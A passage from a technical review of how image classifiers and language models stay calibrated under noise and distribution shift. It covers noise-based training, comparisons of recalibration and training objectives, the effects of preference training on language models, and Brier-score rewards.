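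They reported calibration on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 drawings, cartoons, origami and other renditions of ImageNet objects, but not on these corrupted images. The root-mean-square calibration error was 19.7% with ordinary training, 14.5% with AugMix and 3.9% with NoisyMix. NoisyMix therefore did well on images unlike the training noise, but matching may not explain much of the improvement. Manifold mixup, which blends internal signals as well as images and uses neither noise nor a matching penalty, reached 5.0%. NoisyMix had a clearer advantage over manifold mixup in accuracy, at 45.7% against 39.7%.

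Some of AugMix's operations resemble the benchmark's corruptions, so Ferianc and colleagues also tested the Tiny-ImageNet networks on black-and-white sketches of the same classes. AugMix raised accuracy from 10.4% to 16.9%, so its benefit for accuracy doesn't depend entirely on that resemblance. But its predictions were much too confident, with an ECE of 20.1%, compared with 8.7% without noise in training.

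### A warm-up on pure noise

Cheon and Paik pretrain networks on random noise before training them on real images. They describe the method in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024), and a journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. The method was inspired by the way neurons in an animal's brain fire spontaneously before birth, without input from the senses.

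Cheon and Paik begin by observing that an untrained network is already overconfident. Its random weights produce different logits for different classes even though it has learned nothing. With three classes and logits of 1, 0 and −1, for example, its confidence is 0.67 but its accuracy is about one third.

The warm-up trains the network on arrays of Gaussian random numbers in the same format as a CIFAR image (32 by 32 pixels with three colours). Each array gets a label drawn at random from the ten classes, and every step uses new arrays and labels. The network can learn only that the input doesn't predict the label. Cross-entropy loss is lowest, at ln 10 or about 2.30, when the network gives every class a probability of 0.1. Its confidence therefore falls towards 10%, which is also its accuracy. Ordinary training on real images then begins from these weights.

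Cheon and Paik also tested the network on real photographs from CIFAR-10 and SVHN during the warm-up, before it had trained on any photographs. Its confidence on them fell close to chance, as it did on random arrays.

The main experiments used fully connected networks of two to six layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer. After the warm-up, the networks trained on between 500 and 32,000 CIFAR-10 images. ECE was lower with the warm-up at every depth and training-set size tested. The benefit was largest for deep networks with little data, where ordinary training was most overconfident. In the main comparison, with ten networks per group, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero with the warm-up. The warmed-up networks were also more accurate.

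Higher accuracy alone could have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, so Cheon and Paik also compared networks at points in training where their accuracy was the same. Those with the warm-up were still better calibrated. Starting at the right confidence seems to affect the rest of training. Confidence and accuracy rose together in networks with the warm-up, while in those without it, confidence started too high and stayed above accuracy.

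Cheon and Paik conclude that random initialisation is an underlying cause of miscalibration. Their experiments show that the starting weights matter for small networks and small datasets, but not that those weights explain the overconfidence Guo and colleagues observed, which grew late in training. A long training run on a large dataset might well erase the effect of a warm-up.

After training on CIFAR-10, networks with the warm-up were less confident on unfamiliar SVHN images of house numbers than networks without it, and their confidence separated the two datasets better. But the 2024 experiments did not include photographs with noise, blur or fog, and they compared the warm-up only with ordinary training without a fitted temperature.

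Cheon and Paik acknowledge that their tasks were simple and their networks small, but say they are confident the results will hold for larger models, including language models. A press release from their university, KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, mentions autonomous driving, medicine and the initialisation of nearly all deep learning models as possible uses. Results from fully connected networks trained on at most 32,000 small images are weak evidence for these claims. Still, the warm-up needs no extra labels and no data from the new setting, so it should be relatively easy to test on a larger network.

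### Filtering out fine detail

Frequency-aware gradient rectification, a method from 2025, filters fine detail, or high frequencies, out of training images instead of adding noise. High frequencies are edges, texture and grain, while low frequencies are broad shapes and gradual changes in brightness. Networks often rely on fine texture that noise and compression easily disrupt, and the filtering encourages them to use broader shapes.

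Filtering can harm calibration on clean images, where fine detail is often informative. The method treats clean calibration as a constraint and corrects any training step that would violate it. A standard way to make such a correction is to compare two gradients. Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the loss on filtered images and $g_c$ the gradient of the calibration error on clean ones. If they conflict, meaning that $g_r\cdot g_c<0$, training removes the conflicting part:

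$$g = g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c$$

For example, if $g_r=(3,-1)$ and $g_c=(0,1)$, the corrected gradient is $(3,0)$. The step still helps on filtered images and, if it is small enough, leaves clean calibration unchanged. An added penalty doesn't guarantee this, because a large gain on filtered images can outweigh a decline on clean ones.

This method doesn't need data from the new setting either. But its filter resembles one family of test corruptions, blur, because both remove fine detail, so an improvement on blurred images would be weak evidence of improvement on foggy ones.

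### Matching accuracy at each confidence level

The expectation consistency loss of Dong and colleagues does use data from the new setting, known as target data, together with the original source data. It builds on their condition for calibration to survive a shift, described earlier. For confidence alone, the condition is that answers given with confidence $c$ are right equally often in both settings:

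$$P_s(\hat{Y}=Y\mid\hat{P}=c)=P_t(\hat{Y}=Y\mid\hat{P}=c)$$

The loss penalises differences in accuracy between clean and noisy inputs at the same confidence. Suppose answers with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time on photographs from an old camera and 70% of the time on those from a new, noisier one. To reduce the loss, the network has to lower its confidence on some of the new photographs or classify them better.

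This avoids the main weakness of matching outputs, because a grainy photograph doesn't have to receive the same confidence as a clean one. Its confidence can drop from 0.9 to 0.6, provided that answers with confidence 0.6 are right equally often with both cameras. But this condition isn't sufficient for good calibration. If answers with confidence 0.9 are right 70% of the time with both cameras, the condition is met and the network is still overconfident, so training also has to calibrate it on the source data.

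The other difficulty is that accuracy on the new photographs has to be estimated unless someone has labelled them. The usual justification for such estimates assumes covariate shift, which noise violated in the earlier example with a single retinal measurement. If a clinic can collect even a few hundred labelled photographs from its new camera, it could use them to check the estimate and to fit a temperature.

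## Comparisons of training objectives under natural shifts

Calibration gains on artificial noise may not carry over to a new scanner, hospital, place or population, where many properties of the images change together. Most of the training experiments described so far also lacked an important baseline, cross-entropy with a temperature fitted on clean images and applied to degraded ones. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) includes both natural shifts and this baseline, and crosses five training objectives with ten recalibration methods.

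### Eight tasks and 420 networks

Each task has familiar data, for training and recalibration, and shifted data, for testing only.

| Task | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 and Entity30: photographs in 17 and 30 broad categories | some subtypes of each category | other subtypes |
| iCam: wild animals, 182 classes | some camera locations | other locations |
| DomainNet: objects, 345 classes | photographs | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |
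| EMBED: breast density in mammograms, 4 classes | one scanner model | five other models, and another image type from the first |
| CXR: chest X-rays with or without disease | one collection | another collection |
| RETINA: diabetic eye disease, 5 grades | one collection | two collections from other countries |
| CameLyon: tumours in lymph-node tissue | three hospitals | two hospitals with different staining |

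Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from random starting weights on every task. They also fine-tuned four pretrained models on the photograph tasks and five on the medical ones. They trained one network for each combination of model, task and objective, for a total of 420 networks across five objectives. The averages therefore cover different architectures but not repeated runs of the same one.

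Roschewitz and colleagues compared cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. They used a smoothing strength of 0.05 and an entropy weight of 0.1 on every task. They chose these values for the best average calibration on unshifted data and then kept them fixed, since a user would have no labelled shifted images for tuning.

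This is a fair rule, but a different strength could have produced a different ranking. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained simple classifiers on eight fixed image encoders, most of them built for tissue samples, and varied the penalty on large weights. The encoders' ranking by class separation stayed much the same (mean Kendall's tau of 0.82), but their ranking by ECE was almost uncorrelated with the original ECE ranking (0.02).

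### Objectives before and after recalibration

Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks, and the lowest Brier score in six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was about half that of cross-entropy. Neither penalty was as consistent alone. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy of each class, was similar for all five objectives, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement.

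The combination probably works by lowering confidence. In a two-class problem where the label is certain, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 0.975 with label smoothing at this strength, almost 1 with entropy regularisation, and 0.964 with both. When the true probability is 0.90, either penalty alone lowers the best prediction to 0.88, and both together lower it to 0.86. (Real networks don't reach these minima, so the numbers give the direction of the effect and not its size.)

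After recalibration, no objective consistently beat cross-entropy. For nearly all of the recalibration methods, the differences between objectives were not statistically significant. The objectives may still differ, but any remaining advantage must be small or vary from task to task. The result also counts against the objection that confidence penalties make networks harder to recalibrate, because cross-entropy should then have performed better than the other objectives.

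Someone who can recalibrate therefore has little reason to change the training loss to improve calibration under shift. The combined penalty is more useful when recalibration isn't possible, for instance because a supplier delivers a finished model and the user has no labelled data.

Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on data from the training distribution. The pattern appeared in five tasks (Living17, Entity30, CXR, RETINA and CameLyon), most clearly for the recalibration methods that did best under shift.

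### Recalibrating with unrelated images

Those methods all used familiar labelled images along with photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks. Each texture gets a target that gives every class the same probability. Roschewitz and colleagues found that using about 10% as many textures as familiar calibration images worked well.

A small example shows what the textures do to temperature scaling. Suppose a two-class network gives every image a confidence of 0.90, textures included, and is right on 90% of familiar images. Without textures the best temperature is 1. With them, the confidence that minimises cross-entropy becomes

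$$\frac{0.90 + 0.1\times 0.50}{1.1} = 0.864$$

which corresponds to a temperature of 1.19. The network is now underconfident by about 0.04 on familiar images. On images from a new scanner, where its accuracy is only 0.80, its overconfidence shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. As with any fixed softening, protection under shift comes at the price of underconfidence elsewhere.

For single networks, the methods that used textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, regardless of the training loss. The textures helped even on medical images, which look nothing like them.

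In 2024 Kim and Kwon introduced energy-based calibration, which gives each image its own temperature based on the overall size of its logits. It beat many rival methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, but it used texture images and the standard methods did not. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave plain temperature scaling the same textures, it did at least as well as energy-based calibration under natural shifts. Much of the newer method's advantage on corrupted images may therefore have come from the textures.

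Density-aware calibration, another method designed for shifted data, adjusts the temperature according to how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. It improved calibration considerably on mammograms, worsened it on lymph-node tissue when combined with some recalibration methods, and had little effect on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays.

### Why the textures did not help ensembles

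Roschewitz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of three of their trained networks, chosen at random. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single networks, with or without recalibration. But adding textures often worsened the ensembles' calibration on shifted data, especially on RETINA, EMBED and CameLyon, and worsened it even more on familiar data.

The study gives no reason for this, but work by Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, suggests one. Averaging tends to lower confidence. If $p_k^{(m)}$ is the probability that network $m$ of $M$ gives to class $k$, then

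$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. They are equal only when all members share a top class. For example, if three networks give a retinal image probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for disease, their confidences average 0.80, but the ensemble's confidence is 0.67.

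Averaging the predictions of an ensemble lowers confidence, which improves calibration only if the members were overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup, which left the networks underconfident, and averaging made them more so. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (ECE) of networks with dropout was 4.9% for single models and 9.1% for the ensemble.

Textures and averaging both lower confidence, so combining them can make an ensemble underconfident. Suppose each member is overconfident by 0.10 on shifted images, and averaging lowers confidence by 0.06 and raises accuracy by 0.03. The ensemble is then overconfident by 0.01. If textures also lowered every member's confidence by 0.05, the ensemble would be underconfident by 0.04.

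This can't be the whole explanation. Textures were also harmful when Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated after averaging, and a temperature fitted at that stage already accounts for the confidence lost in averaging.

The two studies also differ on when to recalibrate. Rahaman and Thiery recommend recalibrating after averaging, which could halve the ECE of ordinary ensembles in their tests. Roschewitz and colleagues got lower ECE on shifted data by fitting a temperature to each member before averaging. The results are compatible, because Rahaman and Thiery mainly studied familiar test images and small training sets, and Roschewitz and colleagues also found that recalibrating after averaging was usually better on familiar images. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that calibrated members do not guarantee a calibrated ensemble. Recalibrating members before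 averaging tends to make the ensemble underconfident on familiar images, which offsets the overconfidence caused by a shift.

### What pretraining added

Networks that started from pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. The improvement was especially clear in the Brier score, partly because these networks were also more accurate. Size did not explain the improvement, since a Vision Transformer fine-tuned from pretrained weights was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

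The findings about training objectives changed little. Without recalibration, the combined penalty had the lowest ECE under shift in six of the eight tasks, but it worsened calibration on familiar data in about half of those six. Recalibration with textures still helped single pretrained models considerably. Ensembles of fine-tuned models, each with its own temperature fitted only on familiar images, gave the best results overall. A clinic that could run three networks would probably gain more from this method than from any of the five losses.

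### Training with data from the new setting

The five objectives that Roschewitz and colleagues compared use only familiar data. The expectation consistency loss of Dong and colleagues also uses unlabelled images from the new setting. Their method estimates the true class probabilities in that setting by training a second output layer on the network's internal signals, with labels from the familiar data.

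Dong and colleagues tested their method on two sets of handwritten digits (MNIST and USPS) and one of house-number photographs (SVHN), treating each in turn as the new setting. The table gives ECE in percent for the hardest case, from handwriting to house numbers. The last column compares the method's accuracy with that of ordinary training.

| Network | Ordinary training | Soft-binned ECE penalty | Temperature scaling | Expectation consistency loss | Change in accuracy (points) |
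|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 62.2 | 61.3 | 21.5 | +1.7 |
| ResNet-20 | 68.2 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 36.8 | +2.1 |
| DenseNet-40 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 77.2 | 38.4 | −1.2 |

The soft-binned penalty, which had greatly lowered ECE on familiar images in its original tests, made almost no difference here. Dong and colleagues' loss cut ECE by roughly half to two thirds and reduced accuracy only slightly. The remaining ECE of 21% to 38% is still far too high for a user to rely on the network's confidence. The second output layer is trained on handwriting, so it may also be wrong about house numbers. Calibration with labelled house numbers brought ECE down to about 1% or less.

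Some methods need no data from the new setting. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* that their filtering of fine detail, described earlier, cut an equal-mass version of ECE by 40% on lymph-node images from Camelyon17.

### Unseen subtypes and matched corruption

None of these studies shows whether natural shifts affect confidence in the same way as noise. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) compared the two directly in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained networks to recognise broad categories from some subtypes and tested them on others. For example, a network might learn "bird" from some species and be tested on species that were missing from training. The images are sharp, and the correct label is still "bird".

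Su and colleagues then took test images of the familiar subtypes and applied the 15 standard corruptions at all five severities. For each corruption, they interpolated to the severity that reduced accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did, then averaged over all the corruptions that could be matched. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50, in percentage points. ImageNet-25 and iNaturalist each have 25 broad categories, which in iNaturalist are taxonomic orders.

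| Dataset | Accuracy lost (approximate) | Confidence lost, unseen subtypes | Confidence lost, matched corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 30 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
| Living-17 | 32 | 8.9 | 19.0 |
| Nonliving-26 | 39 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| iNaturalist | 13 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Average | 28 | 9.9 | 17.3 |

Corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points on average, and unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. Accuracy fell by about 11 points more than confidence under corruption and 19 points more on unseen subtypes, so the networks became more overconfident in both cases. Networks lower their confidence on damaged images, but not enough, and lower it much less for an unfamiliar animal in a clear photograph. The iNaturalist figure is the least certain because only three corruptions were mild enough to match.

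Standard remedies did not fully correct calibration on unseen subtypes. A temperature fitted on familiar subtypes lowered ECE on unseen ones by a relative 18% to 57%, with the smallest reduction on ImageNet-25, from 21.7% to 17.8%. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, did worse than a single temperature on three of the four datasets. A temperature fitted on the unseen subtypes lowered their ECE to between 2% and 5%, but raised ECE on familiar ones to about 10%. To use both temperatures, a system would have to identify which images show unseen subtypes.

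Su and colleagues tried to detect images of unseen subtypes with three standard novelty scores. Low confidence worked about as well as any of them, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.74 on three datasets and 0.56 on iNaturalist. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, it detected at most 16% of the images of unseen subtypes. A score based on distance in the network's internal representation was slightly worse than chance, possibly because training on broad categories makes a network insensitive to the differences between subtypes.

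Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On ImageNet-25, the AUROC for this fell from 0.93 on familiar subtypes to 0.78 on unseen ones, and temperature scaling can't correct that.

More varied training data helped. With the number of images per category fixed, training on four subtypes per category instead of one reduced the extra ECE on unseen subtypes from 31 to 23 points.

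The difference between unseen subtypes and corruption may not hold for pretrained models. When Su and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, its confidence fell by 0.52 points for each point of accuracy lost on unseen subtypes and by 0.56 points under corruption. Unseen subtypes still raised its ECE by 12.8 points, compared with 19.2 for the network trained from scratch.

Su and colleagues did not compare training objectives, but in Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments the combined penalty halved ECE on two tasks, one of which was Living17. If networks barely distinguish unseen subtypes from familiar ones, the penalty probably helped on Living17 by lowering confidence on every image, including those of familiar subtypes.

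### Several changes at once

Natural shifts combine changes that were not chosen with a particular method in mind, whereas in a corruption benchmark the training noise can resemble the test noise. However, natural shifts have no scale of severity, and a rise in ECE can have several causes.

One of these is a change in how common each class is, which occurs in four of the eight tasks (CXR, RETINA, iCam and DomainNet). Suppose half the patients in the training data have an eye disease, and a calibrated network gives a certain photograph a probability of 0.80. In a screening programme where only 10% of patients have the disease, the correct probability for the same photograph is

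$$\frac{0.80\times 0.1/0.5}{0.80\times 0.1/0.5 + 0.20\times 0.9/0.5} = 0.31$$

The network is now badly miscalibrated, although the image hasn't changed. A loss that lowers confidence may reduce its calibration error, but that would not show how the loss performs on grainy or blurred images.

Koyun's study tested two kinds of shift separately. In one, classifiers moved between five hospitals with the same definition of a tumour and equal shares of tumour and normal images. In the other, they moved between diagnostic tasks, such as from colon polyps to lymph-node tumours. More training labels generally improved calibration at a new hospital, but in the move from polyps to tumours, more labels raised the ECE of four large encoders from about 0.23 to between 0.44 and 0.49. A study that mixed the two kinds of shift could have found either effect, or no effect.

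Koyun also found that miscalibration on familiar data was mostly underconfidence, which occurred in 252 of 288 combinations of encoder, dataset and amount of training data. Correcting it with temperature scaling did harm when the classifier failed to transfer to the new data. The newer ImageNet models had the same problem under strong corruption.

### How far this applies to noise

Some patterns appear under both artificial and natural shifts. Hekler and colleagues, for instance, found that newer models had lower ECE on both newly collected photographs and corrupted ones. Results under natural shifts also support the suspicion that recalibration alone can provide much of the benefit of confidence penalties.

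None of the eight tasks isolates noise. Lehmann and colleagues call a shift near when the same scene is seen through a degraded sensor, and far when the sensor or region is very different. Most of the shifts here are far. The mammograms come closest to a test of noise because only the scanner changes by design, but a new scanner can alter contrast, resolution and image processing as well as noise. Nobody measured how much noise each scanner added, so the results can't show whether any objective slows the growth of ECE as noise increases.

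The amount of correction needed may also differ between types of shift. In Su and colleagues' tests, if a correction lowered confidence equally in both cases, one that removed the 19 points of overconfidence on unseen subtypes would leave a network about 8 points underconfident under corruption that reduced accuracy by the same amount.

In their large comparison, Roschewitz and colleagues tested four alternatives to cross-entropy, all of which work by limiting confidence. They did not include AugMix, training on noise, or a penalty for different outputs on clean and noisy copies of an image. Their finding that the objective hardly matters after recalibration therefore does not extend to methods that make a network more accurate on damaged images.

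## Language models under preference training and noisy context

An image classifier's confidence is easy to read because it gives every class a probability. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so researchers have to choose which number to treat as its confidence. They have also studied cases where the question is intact but the text supplied with it is irrelevant or false, a kind of noise that image classifiers don't face.

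### Three ways to read confidence

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can use the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D as its next token. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* rescales them so that they add up to one:

$$\hat{p}_j(x)=\frac{\pi(j\mid x)}{\sum_{j'\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\pi(j'\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(j\mid x)$ is the probability of letter $j$ after question $x$. The model then works like a classifier with four classes.

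Calibration is harder to measure on open-ended questions because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) samples 50 responses to each question and groups those with the same meaning. Confidence is the share of responses in the largest group, and accuracy is whether that group's answer is right.

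Researchers can also ask the model to write its confidence as a percentage. This takes one response and no access to the model's internals, but the percentage is generated text. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that responses giving the same answer can include different percentages.

ECEs from these methods are not interchangeable, partly because the methods measure confidence in different answers. Suppose 30 of 50 responses to a maths question are right and the other 20 are scattered over various wrong answers. Sampling gives a confidence of 0.6 in the most common answer, which is right. If most questions follow this pattern, the model is underconfident by about 0.4. But a single response is right only 60% of the time, so a stated confidence of 60% in that response would be well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found this kind of underconfidence in the most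 common answer when models reasoned step by step through school maths problems.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) applies several methods to the same questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The table shows ECE for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, trained only to predict the next token, and the version tuned for conversation.

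| Source of confidence | Base model | Conversational version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Stated percentage | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 0.32 | 0.44 |

These ECEs cover all four options, not only the model's top answer. The stated percentages can add up to more than 100%, unlike the letter probabilities, because the researchers asked about each option separately. A model that assigns 90% to every option has an ECE of 0.65, since only a quarter of the options are right. The 0.51 in the table is therefore not comparable with the 0.17 or with the ECEs of image classifiers. Earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities in conversational models.

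### Calibration before and after preference training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. On part of MMLU, the probabilities that the pretrained GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters closely matched its accuracy. Calibration was significantly worse after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the average score on a set of exams hardly changed (73.7% before and 74.0% after).

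*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that a model trained with human feedback looked very miscalibrated, but that setting its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on several tests. Much of the overconfidence was therefore shared across questions, as in the image networks studied in 2017. The paper warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature can't correct.

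Newer models also become less well calibrated after tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six tuned open models with their base versions. Average ECE, computed from letter probabilities, was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the tuned ones given the same plain prompt. The usual chat format raised it to 0.220. Accuracy rose from 68% to 72% with tuning, and to 73% with the chat format. The increase in ECE ranged from 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B.

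They also found that the confidence models stated in an answer was on average 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. Presenting answers as the user's lowered ECE by the same 18 points, which suggests that this method works by lowering confidence in general. Three of the four options are always wrong, so this test rewards lower confidence.

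Tuning for conversation usually combines supervised training on example responses with preference training, so these comparisons don't separate the two. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three related versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised training, and one further trained with direct preference optimisation. The third was much worse calibrated than the other two. In *Know When You're Wrong*, further supervised training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven benchmarks gave an average ECE of 0.034. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the lost calibration was recoverable. Reinforcement learning on the same data also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the paper attributes this to higher accuracy.

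One possible explanation is that pretraining and supervised training minimise cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, while preference training does not. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument of Błasiok and colleagues from single tokens to whole answers. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right 60% of the time. It could lower its cross-entropy by shifting some of that probability to other answers. To make this shift one token at a time, the model must estimate its own answer probabilities before it writes the first token.

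That is feasible for short factual answers, but not for a maths problem whose answer emerges only after the reasoning. In more than 650 evaluations, base models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, while step-by-step reasoning made calibration worse on maths. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only parts of the argument, but the results fit it well.

### Preference collapse and its repair

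*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* proposes a more specific mechanism, preference collapse. Preference training raises the probability of a preferred answer $y_w$ relative to a rejected answer $y_l$, and tends to go too far:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)} > P(\text{people prefer } y_w \text{ to } y_l)$$

For example, if 70% of people prefer one answer, the trained model might give it 95% of the pair's probability. According to the paper, the same tendency appears on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The models that score answers during reinforcement learning could also contribute, since *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that they often give higher scores to confident responses regardless of correctness.

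The proposed remedy is calibration-aware fine-tuning. Its basic version minimises the cross-entropy of the correct letter, $-\ln\pi(y\mid x)$, on 3,000 questions from three datasets. The researchers left out an explicit calibration penalty because adding one gave similar results.

A regularised version also trains the model to predict the words of the question, which raises accuracy much more, and adds a penalty. It sorts questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin, and uses the penalty to pull the confidence of the top answer towards that accuracy. It repeats these steps as the model changes.

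The researchers tested four models: Vicuna, which had been trained with human feedback, and three others trained with direct preference optimisation. The table gives results in percent on 2,000 further questions from the same three datasets. "Basic" and "regularised" are the two versions of the fine-tuning.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, basic | ECE, regularised | Accuracy before | Accuracy, basic | Accuracy, regularised |
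|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 83.4 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 60.2 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 62.1 | 66.1 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 83.0 |

The researchers chose these four models for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated. The starting ECEs are therefore not typical of preference-trained models.

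Basic fine-tuning clearly beat temperature scaling on the Llama model. On Olmo and Mistral the difference was about 1.5 points or less, some of which could be chance with 2,000 questions. On Arc-Challenge, a dataset that none of the methods had used, temperature scaling was slightly better for Vicuna (2.2% against 3.3%) but much worse for Olmo (11.6% against 2.3%). Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on Arc-Challenge for all four models. It seems to have kept most of the benefit of preference training, since the models assigned the higher probability to the preferred response in a pair slightly more often than before.

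The paper explains the difference between the two versions with a boundary. Let $\pi^*$ be the most accurate model that can have an ECE of zero. Less accurate models are in the calibratable regime, where training can remove miscalibration without lowering accuracy. More accurate ones are in the non-calibratable regime, where some error has to remain. For a suitably trained model in either regime, the classwise error is at most

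$$2\,\bigl|\text{ACC}(\pi^*)-\text{ACC}(\pi)\bigr|$$

If $\pi^*$ is 60% accurate, this limit is 0.10 for a model that is 55% accurate and 0.20 for one that is 70% accurate. The researchers place the original preference-trained models in the calibratable regime and the regularised ones beyond it.

The constant confidence that Chidambaram and Ge tried on ImageNet removes top-answer calibration error at any accuracy, so the boundary is not a strict limit on this kind of calibration. The paper also does not establish where the boundary lies for a given architecture. In an extreme case, training on the calibration penalty alone brought ECE close to zero but reduced accuracy to 25%, the level of guessing.

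The regularised version's large accuracy gains seem specific to the training datasets. On Arc-Challenge, its accuracy was about the same as the basic version's, and its ECE was higher for all four models.

### Adding a proper score to the reward

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write both an answer and a confidence $q$, and subtract a Brier score:

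$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. For an answer with a 70% chance, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the expected reward is also highest for the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would earn the maximum. Replacing the Brier score with cross-entropy, another proper scoring rule, would also fail. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

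Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each requiring facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, after the researchers had removed none, one or both of the two required. The table gives accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence in percent.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy / ECE | Six other datasets, accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7 / 53 | 53.3 / 40 |
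| Reward for correctness only | 63.0 / 37 | 53.9 / 46 |
| Same, with a separate model for confidence | 63.0 / 7 | 53.9 / 24 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1 / 3 | 56.2 / 21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness has the same ECE it would have if it always stated 100% confidence. Its AUROC of 0.50 also indicates that its stated confidence did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The separate confidence model is a stronger baseline, and the model trained with the combined reward still did somewhat better without needing a second large model.

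The reward affected calibration more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty did. Without that reasoning, the ECE of the model trained with the combined reward rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the reasoning to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

On maths, the combined reward cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). A short supervised stage beforehand lowered ECE to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the correctness reward.

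*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had more success with a supervised stage. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce confidence values that the model writes, so the supervised stage uses equal numbers of examples for each target value. This stage improved calibration with five reinforcement-learning methods without lowering accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the correctness and Brier terms and also uses confidence expressed during the reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* trains the distribution of sampled answers instead of using stated percentages.

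The ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is relevant to noise because the contexts include distracting paragraphs, but the training set had the same mix of distraction and missing evidence as the test set. On the six other datasets, the ECE was still 0.21.

### Irrelevant and misleading passages

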